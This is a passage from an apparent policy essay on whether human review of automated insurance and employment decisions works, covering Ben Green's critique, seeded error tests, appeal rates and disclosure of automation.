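The policy scholar Ben Green doubts that lawmakers should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, an ability people mostly lack. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they give governments a false sense of security about flawed or controversial systems and let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility to the people operating them.

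A better certificate could give the customer more reason to accept a bad decision. Suppose the insurer has a rule, based on poor medical evidence, that allows only two weeks of physiotherapy after any knee operation. Its employee reads the notes, applies the rule correctly and refuses the other four weeks. Her statement and the inspector's certificate would both be entirely true, even though the decision was bad.

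Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt it. Seeded tests would supply some of the evidence about oversight. If the insurer's employees caught only 40 of the 120 planted errors, the regulator should stop the insurer from relying on their review, not just publish the figure and let the refusals continue.

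Green's proposal concerns governments, and a private insurer does not normally need public approval for its software. A regulator could still require the insurer to defend its medical rules and its choice of system before any certificate is issued. Without that step, Green's objection still applies, because the procedure tests whether people review decisions, not whether the insurer should be making them this way.

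### Calling the decision automated

The insurer could avoid most of this work by using a simpler process and describing it truthfully: "An automated system refused your claim. You can ask a person to decide it again." This statement is easy to believe because admitting to automation usually gives a company extra duties.

Many companies would probably have to change what they tell people. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO's work with employers suggests that some of this checking would not count as meaningful.

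British law used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with serious effects. It now generally allows them with safeguards, though health data still has stricter rules. This makes it easier for an employer who cannot give every applicant a proper review to admit it and apply the safeguards instead.

With appeals, reviewers also spend their time on cases where somebody has asked for a review. Suppose the insurer refuses 3,000 of its 10,000 claims. If 5% of those customers appeal, as Cigna expected for its PxDx refusals, the insurer has 150 appeals. Spending two hours on each would take 300 hours a month, compared with 1,000 for spending six minutes on every claim. The reviewer could read the whole file and telephone the customer, and no employee would have to sign hundreds of decisions that she had barely seen.

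Appeals can also expose faults that affect other people. UnitedHealthcare's medical policy team receives a monthly report on appeals and overturned decisions and looks for patterns that suggest unclear wording, inconsistent reviewers or new medical evidence, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *United Health Care Undergoes Audit of its Medical Policy Development Process* (2026). The account comes from a review that the company commissioned, but the idea is good. If the insurer found that its system had misread one surgeon's abbreviation, it could reopen every claim with the same abbreviation.

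This approach is weak because most people do not appeal. If 90 of the 3,000 refusals are wrong and those customers also appeal 5% of the time, only four or five of them will get a second decision. Employees who checked every claim and caught half of the wrong refusals would help 45. Appeals would match that only if half of the wrongly refused customers appealed, ten times the share that Cigna expected. Some would not know that the refusal was wrong, and others would be too ill or busy to fight it.

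A real appeal would have to be much easier to make than most are now. The customer should be able to start one by replying to the letter, and the insurer should keep paying for treatment until somebody decides the appeal. The insurer should also have experts re-examine a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed, and publish how many were wrong.

Even then, an appeal may come too late. A patient with acne can stop using a cream and message a doctor, but a worker who wins her job back after three months may already have lost her flat. If the harm could be serious or immediate, a person should review the case before the decision takes effect. If it would be small and easy to reverse, declaring the decision automated is probably better than a six-minute review of doubtful quality, though some laws rule this option out, including California's laws on medical refusals and dismissals.

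The insurer could also rubber-stamp the appeals, so customers would need evidence that a person had reviewed them. With only 150 appeals, a witness could watch every review live. At two hours per appeal, the witness's time would raise the total from 300 hours to 600, still far less than spending six minutes on every claim would take. Each customer who appealed would then receive a certificate from someone who had watched the review of her case.
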